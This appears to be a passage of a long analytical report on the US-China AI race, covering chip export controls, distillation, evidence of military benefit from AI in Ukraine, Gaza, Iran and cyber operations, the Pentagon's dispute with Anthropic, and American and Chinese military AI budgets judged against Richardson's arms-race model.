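The main American tool for keeping the lead is restricting China's access to advanced chips, and there is good evidence that China is short of them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders have played down hopes of overtaking the United States. Their statements deserve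 some weight, because companies seeking customers and investors don't usually advertise their weaknesses.

China can't easily make up the shortage itself. American pressure has kept the most advanced chip-making machines out of the country, so its factories have to use older equipment that produces fewer working chips at a higher cost. Fast memory is also scarce. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese suppliers will make for it in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but as Qian points out, extra power doesn't help a lab that has too few chips to use it.

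The best evidence against the US chip controls is that the gap hasn't obviously widened. Washington restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, and since 2023 Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's recent progress raises doubts about how useful the restrictions are.

Without the controls, however, China might have caught up. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress tried to estimate part of compute's contribution. It put the American advantage in training compute at about 16 times and calculated that this should give the US a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributed most of the difference to distillation. If that is right, the chip shortage slows China considerably, but copying undoes much of the effect. However, the calculation assumes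 that analysts can reliably convert compute into months of progress, and the shortage has causes besides export controls, including Chinese labs' smaller budgets.

Chinese labs have also learned to use chips more efficiently because chips are scarce. Chan describes models that activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, and others that store numbers less precisely to save memory. American labs use similar methods, but Chinese labs depend on them more. A lab keeps this knowledge even if it later gets more chips.

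The effect of export controls on China's chip industry may last longer still. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, but by 2025 domestic companies supplied nearly 41%. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chip-making in the longer term. That trade-off will look better to someone who expects AGI within a few years than to someone who expects decades of competition.

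This disagreement matters for Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale would greatly weaken US export controls. But Chinese labs that can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to help Huawei improve its own.

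### Rented chips and smuggled chips

The older US export controls covered physical shipments of chips, so Chinese developers could rent time on Nvidia chips in places such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, which is less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates Horinger holds. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later takes on Chinese customers.

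Exporters also need licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. The department formally cancelled Biden's unenforced worldwide rules on access to compute, including their control on exporting model weights.

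Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion in chips to China through Malaysia. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The week before the new rule came out, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once ran Megaspeed.

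The government hasn't always wanted to enforce its own rules. In ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), President Trump suggests that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The department announced the new rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Like the H200 sales, such a delay would be hard to reconcile with a belief that every month of the lead is decisive.

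The loopholes also make it harder to judge export controls by results. If Chinese labs trained good models on rented or smuggled American chips, their success shows that enforcement was poor, not that chips don't matter. The November rule should provide a better test, but models take months to train, so any effect will take some time to appear.

Members of Congress want to go further. The House has passed a bill on remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, tracking where chips go, and making the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on sales to Chinese chip-makers.

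### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively and maliciously distilling American models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already described campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was querying the models. China's embassy has dismissed similar accusations against Moonshot as entirely unfounded.

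Few outsiders doubt that Chinese labs distil American models to some extent, but they disagree about how much this explains the labs' progress. Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, argues that Chinese labs have stayed close by distilling American models and exploiting gaps in export controls, and that closing both routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an AI researcher says distillation is not the major factor. Chan agrees that distillation can improve a model only so far, and notes that American researchers recognise Chinese labs' published research as original.

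Hacking skills are a partial test of how much Chinese labs rely on copying American models. American companies block many hacking requests on the public versions of their models, so a lab that relied heavily on copying should have trouble learning to hack. Kimi K3's poor results on browser flaws fit this explanation, but GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cyber skills (about four months) than overall (six months). Copying probably helps Chinese labs, but nobody outside them can yet say whether it accounts for a tenth or half of their progress.

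The surest way to stop a foreign lab from copying a model is to deny foreigners access to it, and the US government briefly tried this in June 2026. It limited Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* recounts that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later. The suspension can't have affected GLM-5.2, which Z.ai must already have trained, and it was too short to reveal much about later models. But it gave foreign companies a reason to consider a Chinese model that they could download and keep using regardless of later US decisions.

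## Whether an AI lead has produced a military edge

An AI lead has produced a military edge if the side that has better AI, or uses AI better, fights more successfully because of it. The evidence has to be a change in results, such as finding more of the right targets, losing fewer aircraft, or doing the same job in less time or for less money. Counting the soldiers who have accounts on an AI system establishes only that the army has the system. Results also need a comparison, since an army that wins with AI might have won without it.

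No war has yet set American AI against Chinese AI, so the best evidence comes from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Armies there have used AI heavily but have rarely published figures that separate its effect from that of other factors.

### Drones in Ukraine

A small attack drone usually depends on a radio link to its pilot, and Russian jamming often breaks that link before the drone reaches its target. With AI guidance, once the pilot chooses a target, the software locks onto it and the drone can finish the attack without the link. According to Trench Art, Ukraine began using this software on a large scale in short-range drones in 2025 and in longer-range ones in 2026.

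The most useful measurement comes from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which found that AI raised a drone's odds of hitting its target "three- or four-fold", according to Breaking Defense (2025). With a fourfold improvement, a unit that used to need eight drones for each hit would need two.

Part of the gain may be due to better drones or more experienced pilots in the units that got the software first. Drones can also avoid jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam. A Ukrainian pilot who expected to see more of those cables told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly noted that a person still had to identify the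 target and retrain the software for new surroundings.

Ukraine has since used AI guidance much more widely. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukrainian forces had sent more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, who thinks Ukraine's drones are pushing Russian supply lines farther from the front. That would be a change in battlefield results, though the number of drones launched doesn't show how many hit their targets.

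AI still plays a small part in air defence. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November. By comparison, Russia has routinely launched 700 drones and missiles in a single day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, a study of the Iran war.

The biggest figures from Ukraine cover all drone strikes, including those where a person flew the drone all the way to the target, so they don't measure the use of AI. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov credits drones with over 95% of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). President Zelensky's office counted almost 820,000 drone hits in 2025 (Dnevnik.hr, *Ukrajina se gotovo ekskluzivno prebacila na dronove*).

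Ukraine's success supports the view that a military edge comes from using AI better more than the view that it comes from having better models. Its engineers started with publicly available models, which Russia could have used too, and retrained them on data from the front. The Australian Army Research Centre likewise considers the ability to design, build and adapt drones quickly a core factor in battlefield success. A country can do all of this without owning the best frontier model.

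### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel used AI in Gaza mainly to find targets faster than human analysts could. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) cites the Israeli magazine +972, which reported that the air force used to run out of targets of military value when it struck 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", kept the target list full. Israel said it had hit 11,000 targets in 23 days.

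This large increase in targets doesn't show that the extra ones were worth hitting. An air force can also lengthen its list by accepting weaker evidence or less important targets, and +972 reported that operators spent very little time checking Habsora's suggestions. Another Israeli system, Lavender, had a 10% false positive rate, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, which may mean that one in ten of its targets was a mistake.

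The United States used AI in a similar way in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture. Anthropic's Claude, part of Maven since late 2024, helped commanders list and rank targets. They could then choose a weapon and a unit on the same screen. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

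Airwars compared the opening days with earlier campaigns.

| Campaign | Targets announced | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State | Just over 3,000 in the first six months | About 17 |
| United States against the Houthis in Yemen, 2025 | More than 1,000 in 52 days | Just under 20 |
| Israel against Iran, June 2025 | 900 in 12 days | 75 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 in 23 days | 478 |
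| United States and Israel against Iran, 2026 | About 4,000 in four days | 1,000 |

Airwars took the pace of strikes in 2026 as a sign that AI was feeding American target lists. But Claude was already part of Maven when the United States fought the Houthis, and Israel already had Habsora when it attacked Iran in June 2025. Both campaigns were far slower, so AI alone isn't enough to produce a high rate of strikes. The number of aircraft, the size of the enemy and the government's aims also matter.

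According to CSIS, the first day's targets in the 2026 campaign came from a list that US Central Command had kept for a long time. CSIS adds that once American forces had weakened Iran's air defences, they could switch from missiles costing about $3.5 million each to bombs costing less than $100,000, so air dominance explains the fall in costs better than software does. It says the pace then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and identifying and checking new targets, which Maven was supposed to speed up, took time.

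Most claims about speed come from officials who run or use these systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports measurements from the Air Force's 2025 wargames, where machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Two systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, though a commander would still have to pick a good one for each problem.

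The most important claim about results comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who told senators in May that AI had cut the time needed to get top-secret warnings into cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. He said the Air Force had data indicating that this had "saved a lot of aircraft", according to Military Times' *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (2026). This is plausible, because a warning that arrives half an hour late may be useless. But he didn't say how many aircraft were saved, and Iran had reportedly destroyed about 24 Reaper drones by then. Outsiders can't check his claim without an estimate of how many aircraft the United States would have lost without the faster warnings.

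Speed also doesn't correct bad information. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Klare puts the total above 170. Central Command's preliminary assessment was that its maps didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. The school then went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Human error and the technology could both have contributed, since people failed to update the map and the faster process gave them less time to notice.

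Cooper said that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. But by July he had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. AI may have made the bombing more efficient without helping to end the war.

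Iran is also a poor stand-in for China. American aircraft could attack it with relative impunity, as Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* explains. Maven hasn't yet had to work against an enemy that can contest the airspace and attack the networks Maven depends on.

### Cyber operations

The strongest evidence that better models give a country a military edge comes from hacking, where an intelligence agency can start using a new model almost as soon as it becomes available. The American lead in hacking also looks large, judging by the Chinese model Kimi K3's poor results on browser flaws.

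Anthropic and American intelligence agencies tested Mythos on some of the government's most secure systems. An official told the Associated Press that the model found vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which declined to comment. The official's version is safer to rely on, because finding a vulnerability is only the first step in breaking into a system.

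The NSA uses Mythos for both defence and offence. It has used the model to look for weaknesses in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency. It is unclear whether the NSA has used the model in live operations.

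Officials thought losing Mythos would hurt the NSA. A recently departed senior official told the New York Times that shutting down the agency's use of it would have been "unilateral disarmament" (*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026). NSA officials argued that patching the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. These opinions carry some weight because they were inconvenient for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and was arguing in court that Anthropic was a security risk. Even so, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House limited its use (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

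None of this shows that a better model has won a contest between states. Chinese hackers got into American communications networks and infrastructure in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns during the Biden administration, before Mythos existed. A lead in models is also worth less if a rival can use them under a false name. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases.

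### Two million users

The most striking American figures for those who stress better use of AI come from GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before the platform opened in December 2025. By September 2026, up to 2 million were using the platform each week, according to MeriTalk. It is meant to serve three million people.

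The figures in between come from BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026), and Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | About 80,000 | People using any AI in the department | MeriTalk |
| Early 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users so far | BGR |
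| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Daily users | Constantin |
| July 2026 | 1.7 million | Users, with no period given | Edwards |
| September 2026 | Up to 2 million | People using it in a week | MeriTalk |

Use has grown, but these numbers don't form a single series. A unique user may have logged in only once. The June figure may not be a daily count, since Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, gives the same 1.5 million simply as the number of workers who use the platform.

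User counts also don't show what people do with the system. Early users praised it for writing memos, making slides and drafting award recommendations, but some service members doubted that it was a "military force multiplier". Pentagon officials have boasted of using it to write reports to Congress. That could free staff for more important work, or it could make reports longer without making them more useful. To find out, the Pentagon would need to compare similar offices with and without the system, measuring how long tasks take and how many mistakes people make.

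There is better evidence that the Pentagon now gets new models faster. An official told the New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Hegseth's January strategy allows 30 days. Faster access removes one of the delays that could waste an American lead, but it isn't evidence that new models let troops do anything they couldn't do with last year's.

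### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A military can also lose access to a good model for reasons unrelated to its rivals. *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared* (Gold, 2026) reports that Claude was the first AI system on the US military's classified network. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic wouldn't allow autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not insert itself into the chain of command.

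Talks broke down on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The military still used Claude in the war because it was already part of Maven.

The ban then became confusing for the companies that had to obey it. In mid-July the Air Force ordered large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month, the Air Force told them to ignore the order for now.

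The courts disagreed too. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon has since said it no longer uses Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending in November (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

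The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since a commander can't plan around a tool that may refuse an order. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic wouldn't let the military use its software for battlefield management. That very broad description of the company's limits is hard to reconcile with Claude's use in Maven, which was for battlefield management.

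It is unclear how much capability the Pentagon gave up. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. It had also signed deals with OpenAI, Google and others. If their models rank targets as well as Claude did, the military didn't need the best model for that job. If they do it worse, the United States weakened itself in a dispute with one of its own companies. *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* (The Decoder) reports that the NSA's work was exempt from the ban, which suggests that officials thought Mythos was much harder to replace.

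### China's armed forces

China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so most of what outsiders know about its military AI comes from research papers and purchasing records. Reuters reviewed many of these in October 2025 and found the military and its suppliers working with DeepSeek's models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

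These claims have the same weakness as many American ones, because they come from the people who built the systems and concern speed rather than results. Patents and prototypes also don't show what ordinary units can use.

Chinese experts have written openly about the obstacles to their military's use of AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of their journal articles and found concerns about poor military data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders couldn't trust. The United States shares some of these problems, but it has far more data from recent combat. China's shortage of chips matters less for tasks that a small model can do, such as those AI performs on Ukraine's drones.

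### From a better model to an advantage

There is good evidence that AI guidance helps drones hit targets despite jamming, and that frontier models quickly find flaws in secure networks. AI probably also shortens some staff work, though officials have published little of the data behind their claims. The evidence is weakest for the claim that matters most to people who want to win the AI race, that a lead of several months over China produces an advantage in war. Ukraine's drones didn't depend on such a lead, and Israel and the United States were already far stronger in the air than their opponents.

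The Pentagon could partly test whether an AI lead produces a military edge by running an exercise. It could give one team the newest American model and another team a model from eight months earlier, then compare their losses and mistakes. If the teams planned about equally well but differed greatly at hacking, the lead would be worth protecting mainly for cyber operations.

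## Whether rivalry explains the spending

Governments fund military AI hoping for an advantage, usually long before anyone can measure it. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $100 billion for AI and autonomous systems. President Trump has defended the wider defence request as a way to stay ahead of China. But officials can cite a rival when asking for money they would have wanted anyway. Rivalry explains the spending only if some of it is a response to China.

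### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War, wrote down the standard mathematical model of an arms race. He assumed that three things change a country's military spending. Reaction to the rival's spending pushes it up. Fatigue, the burden of what the country already spends, pulls it down. A constant covers every other motive, such as ambition, other enemies and domestic politics. If one country spends x and the other spends y, then:

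- change in x = ky − ax + g
- change in y = lx − by + h

k and l measure reaction, a and b measure fatigue, and g and h are the constants. Spending settles, meaning both changes reach zero, only if fatigue outweighs reaction (ab > kl).

Suppose, as an invented example, that two rival countries each spend $10 billion for their own reasons, plus half of whatever the other spends. If both start at $10 billion, each raises its spending to $15 billion, then $17.5 billion, and so on toward $20 billion. They settle there because $10 billion plus half of $20 billion is $20 billion. Without the rivalry, each would spend $10 billion, so rivalry accounts for half the total. If each instead matched the other dollar for dollar on top of its own $10 billion, spending would keep rising.

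An outsider sees only that each country spends $20 billion, which could also happen if the two ignored each other and each had other reasons to spend that much. An event that changes one country's motives but not the other's helps tell these cases apart. Suppose a war elsewhere raises the first country's constant from $10 billion to $16 billion. Its spending rises to $28 billion, and its rival's rises to $24 billion. Since the rival has no part in the war, its extra $4 billion indicates a reaction to the first country's spending.

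Economists have tested whether one country's military spending follows its rival's, after allowing for the first country's own past spending. J. Paul Dunne and Ron Smith surveyed the results in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007). Spending by India and Pakistan fitted Richardson's equations fairly well over several decades, but spending by Greece and Turkey, also hostile neighbours, mostly did not.

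AI budgets are too new for such a test. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reports that the Pentagon first gave autonomy its own section in its fiscal 2026 budget request, and China publishes no comparable figure. The remaining evidence is cruder: what officials say the money is for, when they asked for it, and which items they would probably want even if China were not a rival.

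### What the Pentagon asked for

American defence money normally goes through three stages. The president requests it. Congress authorizes it in a yearly policy act, which sets what the Pentagon may do and how much it may spend. Congress then appropriates it in a separate law, which provides the money. Headlines are usually about the president's request.

For fiscal 2025, the Biden administration requested $1.8 billion for AI. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and another $3.1 billion for defences against drones. The AI and autonomy figures count different things, so they don't show a sevenfold rise in AI spending. Of the $13.4 billion, $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, including remotely operated ones, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Much of that would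 pay for airframes and engines.

The 2027 request was far larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy as follows.

| Item | Request, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | 46.0 |
| Drones for air, land and sea | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supply networks for autonomous systems | 13.5 |
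| Software that lets autonomous systems work together | 4.5 |
| Operators, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence", with details classified | 2.4 |
| Extra money for the Pace-Setting Projects | 0.5 |

The five drone items total $53.6 billion. With another $1 billion from the ordinary budget, they make up the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG. The Pentagon created DAWG in 2025 to succeed Replicator, a Biden-era programme for buying thousands of cheap drones. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and would get $54.6 billion in 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described the increase as apparently the largest in one year for any defence programme or office.

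The increase of about 240 times is accurate for DAWG but overstates growth across the Pentagon, because most earlier autonomy money went to other offices. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, showed how widely the department had scattered it. A fairer comparison uses total funding for drones and counter-drone weapons, which rose from $16.5 billion requested for 2026 to about $74 billion for 2027, or about four and a half times as much. Even this comparison overstates the growth, because the later figure includes some munitions and the Pentagon describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment.

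The $46 billion is the biggest item for AI itself, and the first large figure attached to Hegseth's promise of compute "from datacenters to the edge". It would pay for data centres to train and run models, regional centres near major commands, and computers in containers that units could take with them. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" at only $29.5 billion. The service counts only procurement and research money, so part of the difference is probably in other accounts.

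The seven projects at the centre of Hegseth's AI strategy would get an extra $500 million between them. In the same package, the Pentagon requested $870 million for school vouchers for military families.

### The $350 billion package

All $102.5 billion was in a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass separately from the ordinary defence budget of about $1.1 trillion. Together, the package and the ordinary budget bring the Pentagon's request to $1.45 trillion, 44% more than in 2026. Trump's figure of $1.5 trillion also includes defence work in other departments.

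The administration chose reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority. Ordinary spending bills usually need 60 of its 100 votes. Republicans had used reconciliation in 2025 to provide about $152 billion for defence without Democratic support. According to the Congressional Research Service, Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said the administration also chose reconciliation because the package suited one-off increases and gave the department more freedom over when to commit the money.

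Senior Republicans objected well before the elections. In June, Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, called another such bill "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

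Appropriators had their own power to protect, because the armed services committees write the defence part of a reconciliation bill, but they also had practical complaints. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. They also objected to paying for long-term munitions contracts with one-time money. Companies want to know that orders will continue before they decide to build a missile factory.

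In July the House voted to start a much smaller reconciliation bill, with $60 billion for defence. It passed by two votes, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026), and the Senate did not vote on its own version before the elections.

The Democrats then won both chambers, which left Republicans until January to pass a bill on their own. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by Holland & Knight, explained that this was unlikely because Republicans still disagreed about the bill's size and some departing members might not turn up to vote. Senate Republicans urged passage in a closed meeting on 10 November, but on 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the plan was probably no longer viable. He still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's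 *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

### What Congress has done so far

The money for DAWG looks very different at each stage.

| Stage | Amount for DAWG |
|---|---|
| Received in fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| 2027 request, separate package | $53.6 billion |
| 2027 request, ordinary budget | $1.0 billion |
| House authorization bill, July | $1.0 billion |
| Senate Armed Services Committee authorization bill, June | $1.0 billion |
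| House Appropriations Committee bill, June | $1.0 billion |
| Senate Appropriations Committee draft, November | An additional $3 billion |
| Full-year 2027 appropriation, by 5 December | None |

In the November draft, Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion from the separate package into the ordinary budget. Most of it was for munitions, missile defence and F-35 fighters, judging by the highlights in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If DAWG's extra $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, the group would get about 7% of what the administration wanted, but about 18 times what it received in 2026.

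The AI infrastructure plan is in a weaker position. The administration requested no money for it in the ordinary budget, and the House and Senate bills that the Congressional Research Service compared in September included none.

The House passed its version of the authorization act in July, but the full Senate has not passed one, and negotiators are working from the Senate committee's text. That text would withhold part of DAWG's money until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws require. A temporary measure funds the government until 11 December. Report's *Donald Trump urges Congress not to cut $1.5 trillion budget* (2026) relays a Washington Post warning that Congress may fail to pass a yearly defence bill for the first time in 65 years. It cites disputes over Iran and dissatisfaction with Hegseth as the reasons, not disagreement about China or AI.

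The $54.6 billion is a request, and Congress has not provided the money. The figure is therefore evidence of what the administration wanted in April, but it does not prove there is an arms race.

### Civilian research and private data centres

Rivalry has done much less for civilian research. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators endorsed the 2021 national security commission's target of $32 billion a year. Civilian agencies were spending less than a tenth of that in the mid-2020s, roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a year by the government's tallies, depending on how one counts projects that only partly involve AI.

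The commission's warnings about China were evidently not enough to secure the money. A research grant has fewer defenders in Congress than a missile factory, which brings jobs to a particular district and has a contractor who will lobby for it.

Companies spend far more than either the Pentagon or the civilian agencies. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together put roughly $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, most of it for data centres. That is nearly nine times what the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure. The companies expected customers to pay for it, and their most immediate competitors were one another. Officials have used China to argue for faster building permits, which may have helped some projects along. But most of these data centres would make commercial sense even if China had no AI industry. If spending on them belongs in Richardson's equations at all, it belongs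 in the constant term.

### What China spends

China publishes its total defence budget but no figure for military AI. Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried to estimate the state's AI spending from documents.

*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, 2019) estimates that the Chinese government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, including $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for defence. The estimate is based on budget figures and grant programmes, with assumptions about what share went to AI. Those assumptions are mostly guesswork, so the top of the range is about four times the bottom. Even so, the estimate contradicted claims, common in Washington at the time, that Beijing was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research.

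In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. They estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Their method misses secret contracts, which probably include some of the most important ones, and it can't separate the cost of the AI from the cost of the equipment around it.

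Much higher figures usually include construction. In 2025, Bank of America analysts forecast that the Chinese government would invest up to 400 billion yuan, about $56 billion, in AI that year. The forecast covered capital investment, including data centres and energy, so it isn't evidence that spending on AI research had risen tenfold since 2018. There is no reliable figure for 2026, and outsiders can say only that China's military AI spending was in the low billions of dollars around 2020 and has probably grown since.

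Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027* reports a much larger claim by Trump, that China's military spending as a whole exceeds $4 trillion including subsidies, or about a fifth of the Chinese economy. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated $314 billion for 2024. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute estimated $711 billion for 2022, one of the highest well-known estimates. Governments react to what they believe a rival spends, so they can base a budget on a wrong number. But Trump had settled on $1.5 trillion almost a year before he used the $4 trillion figure to defend it.

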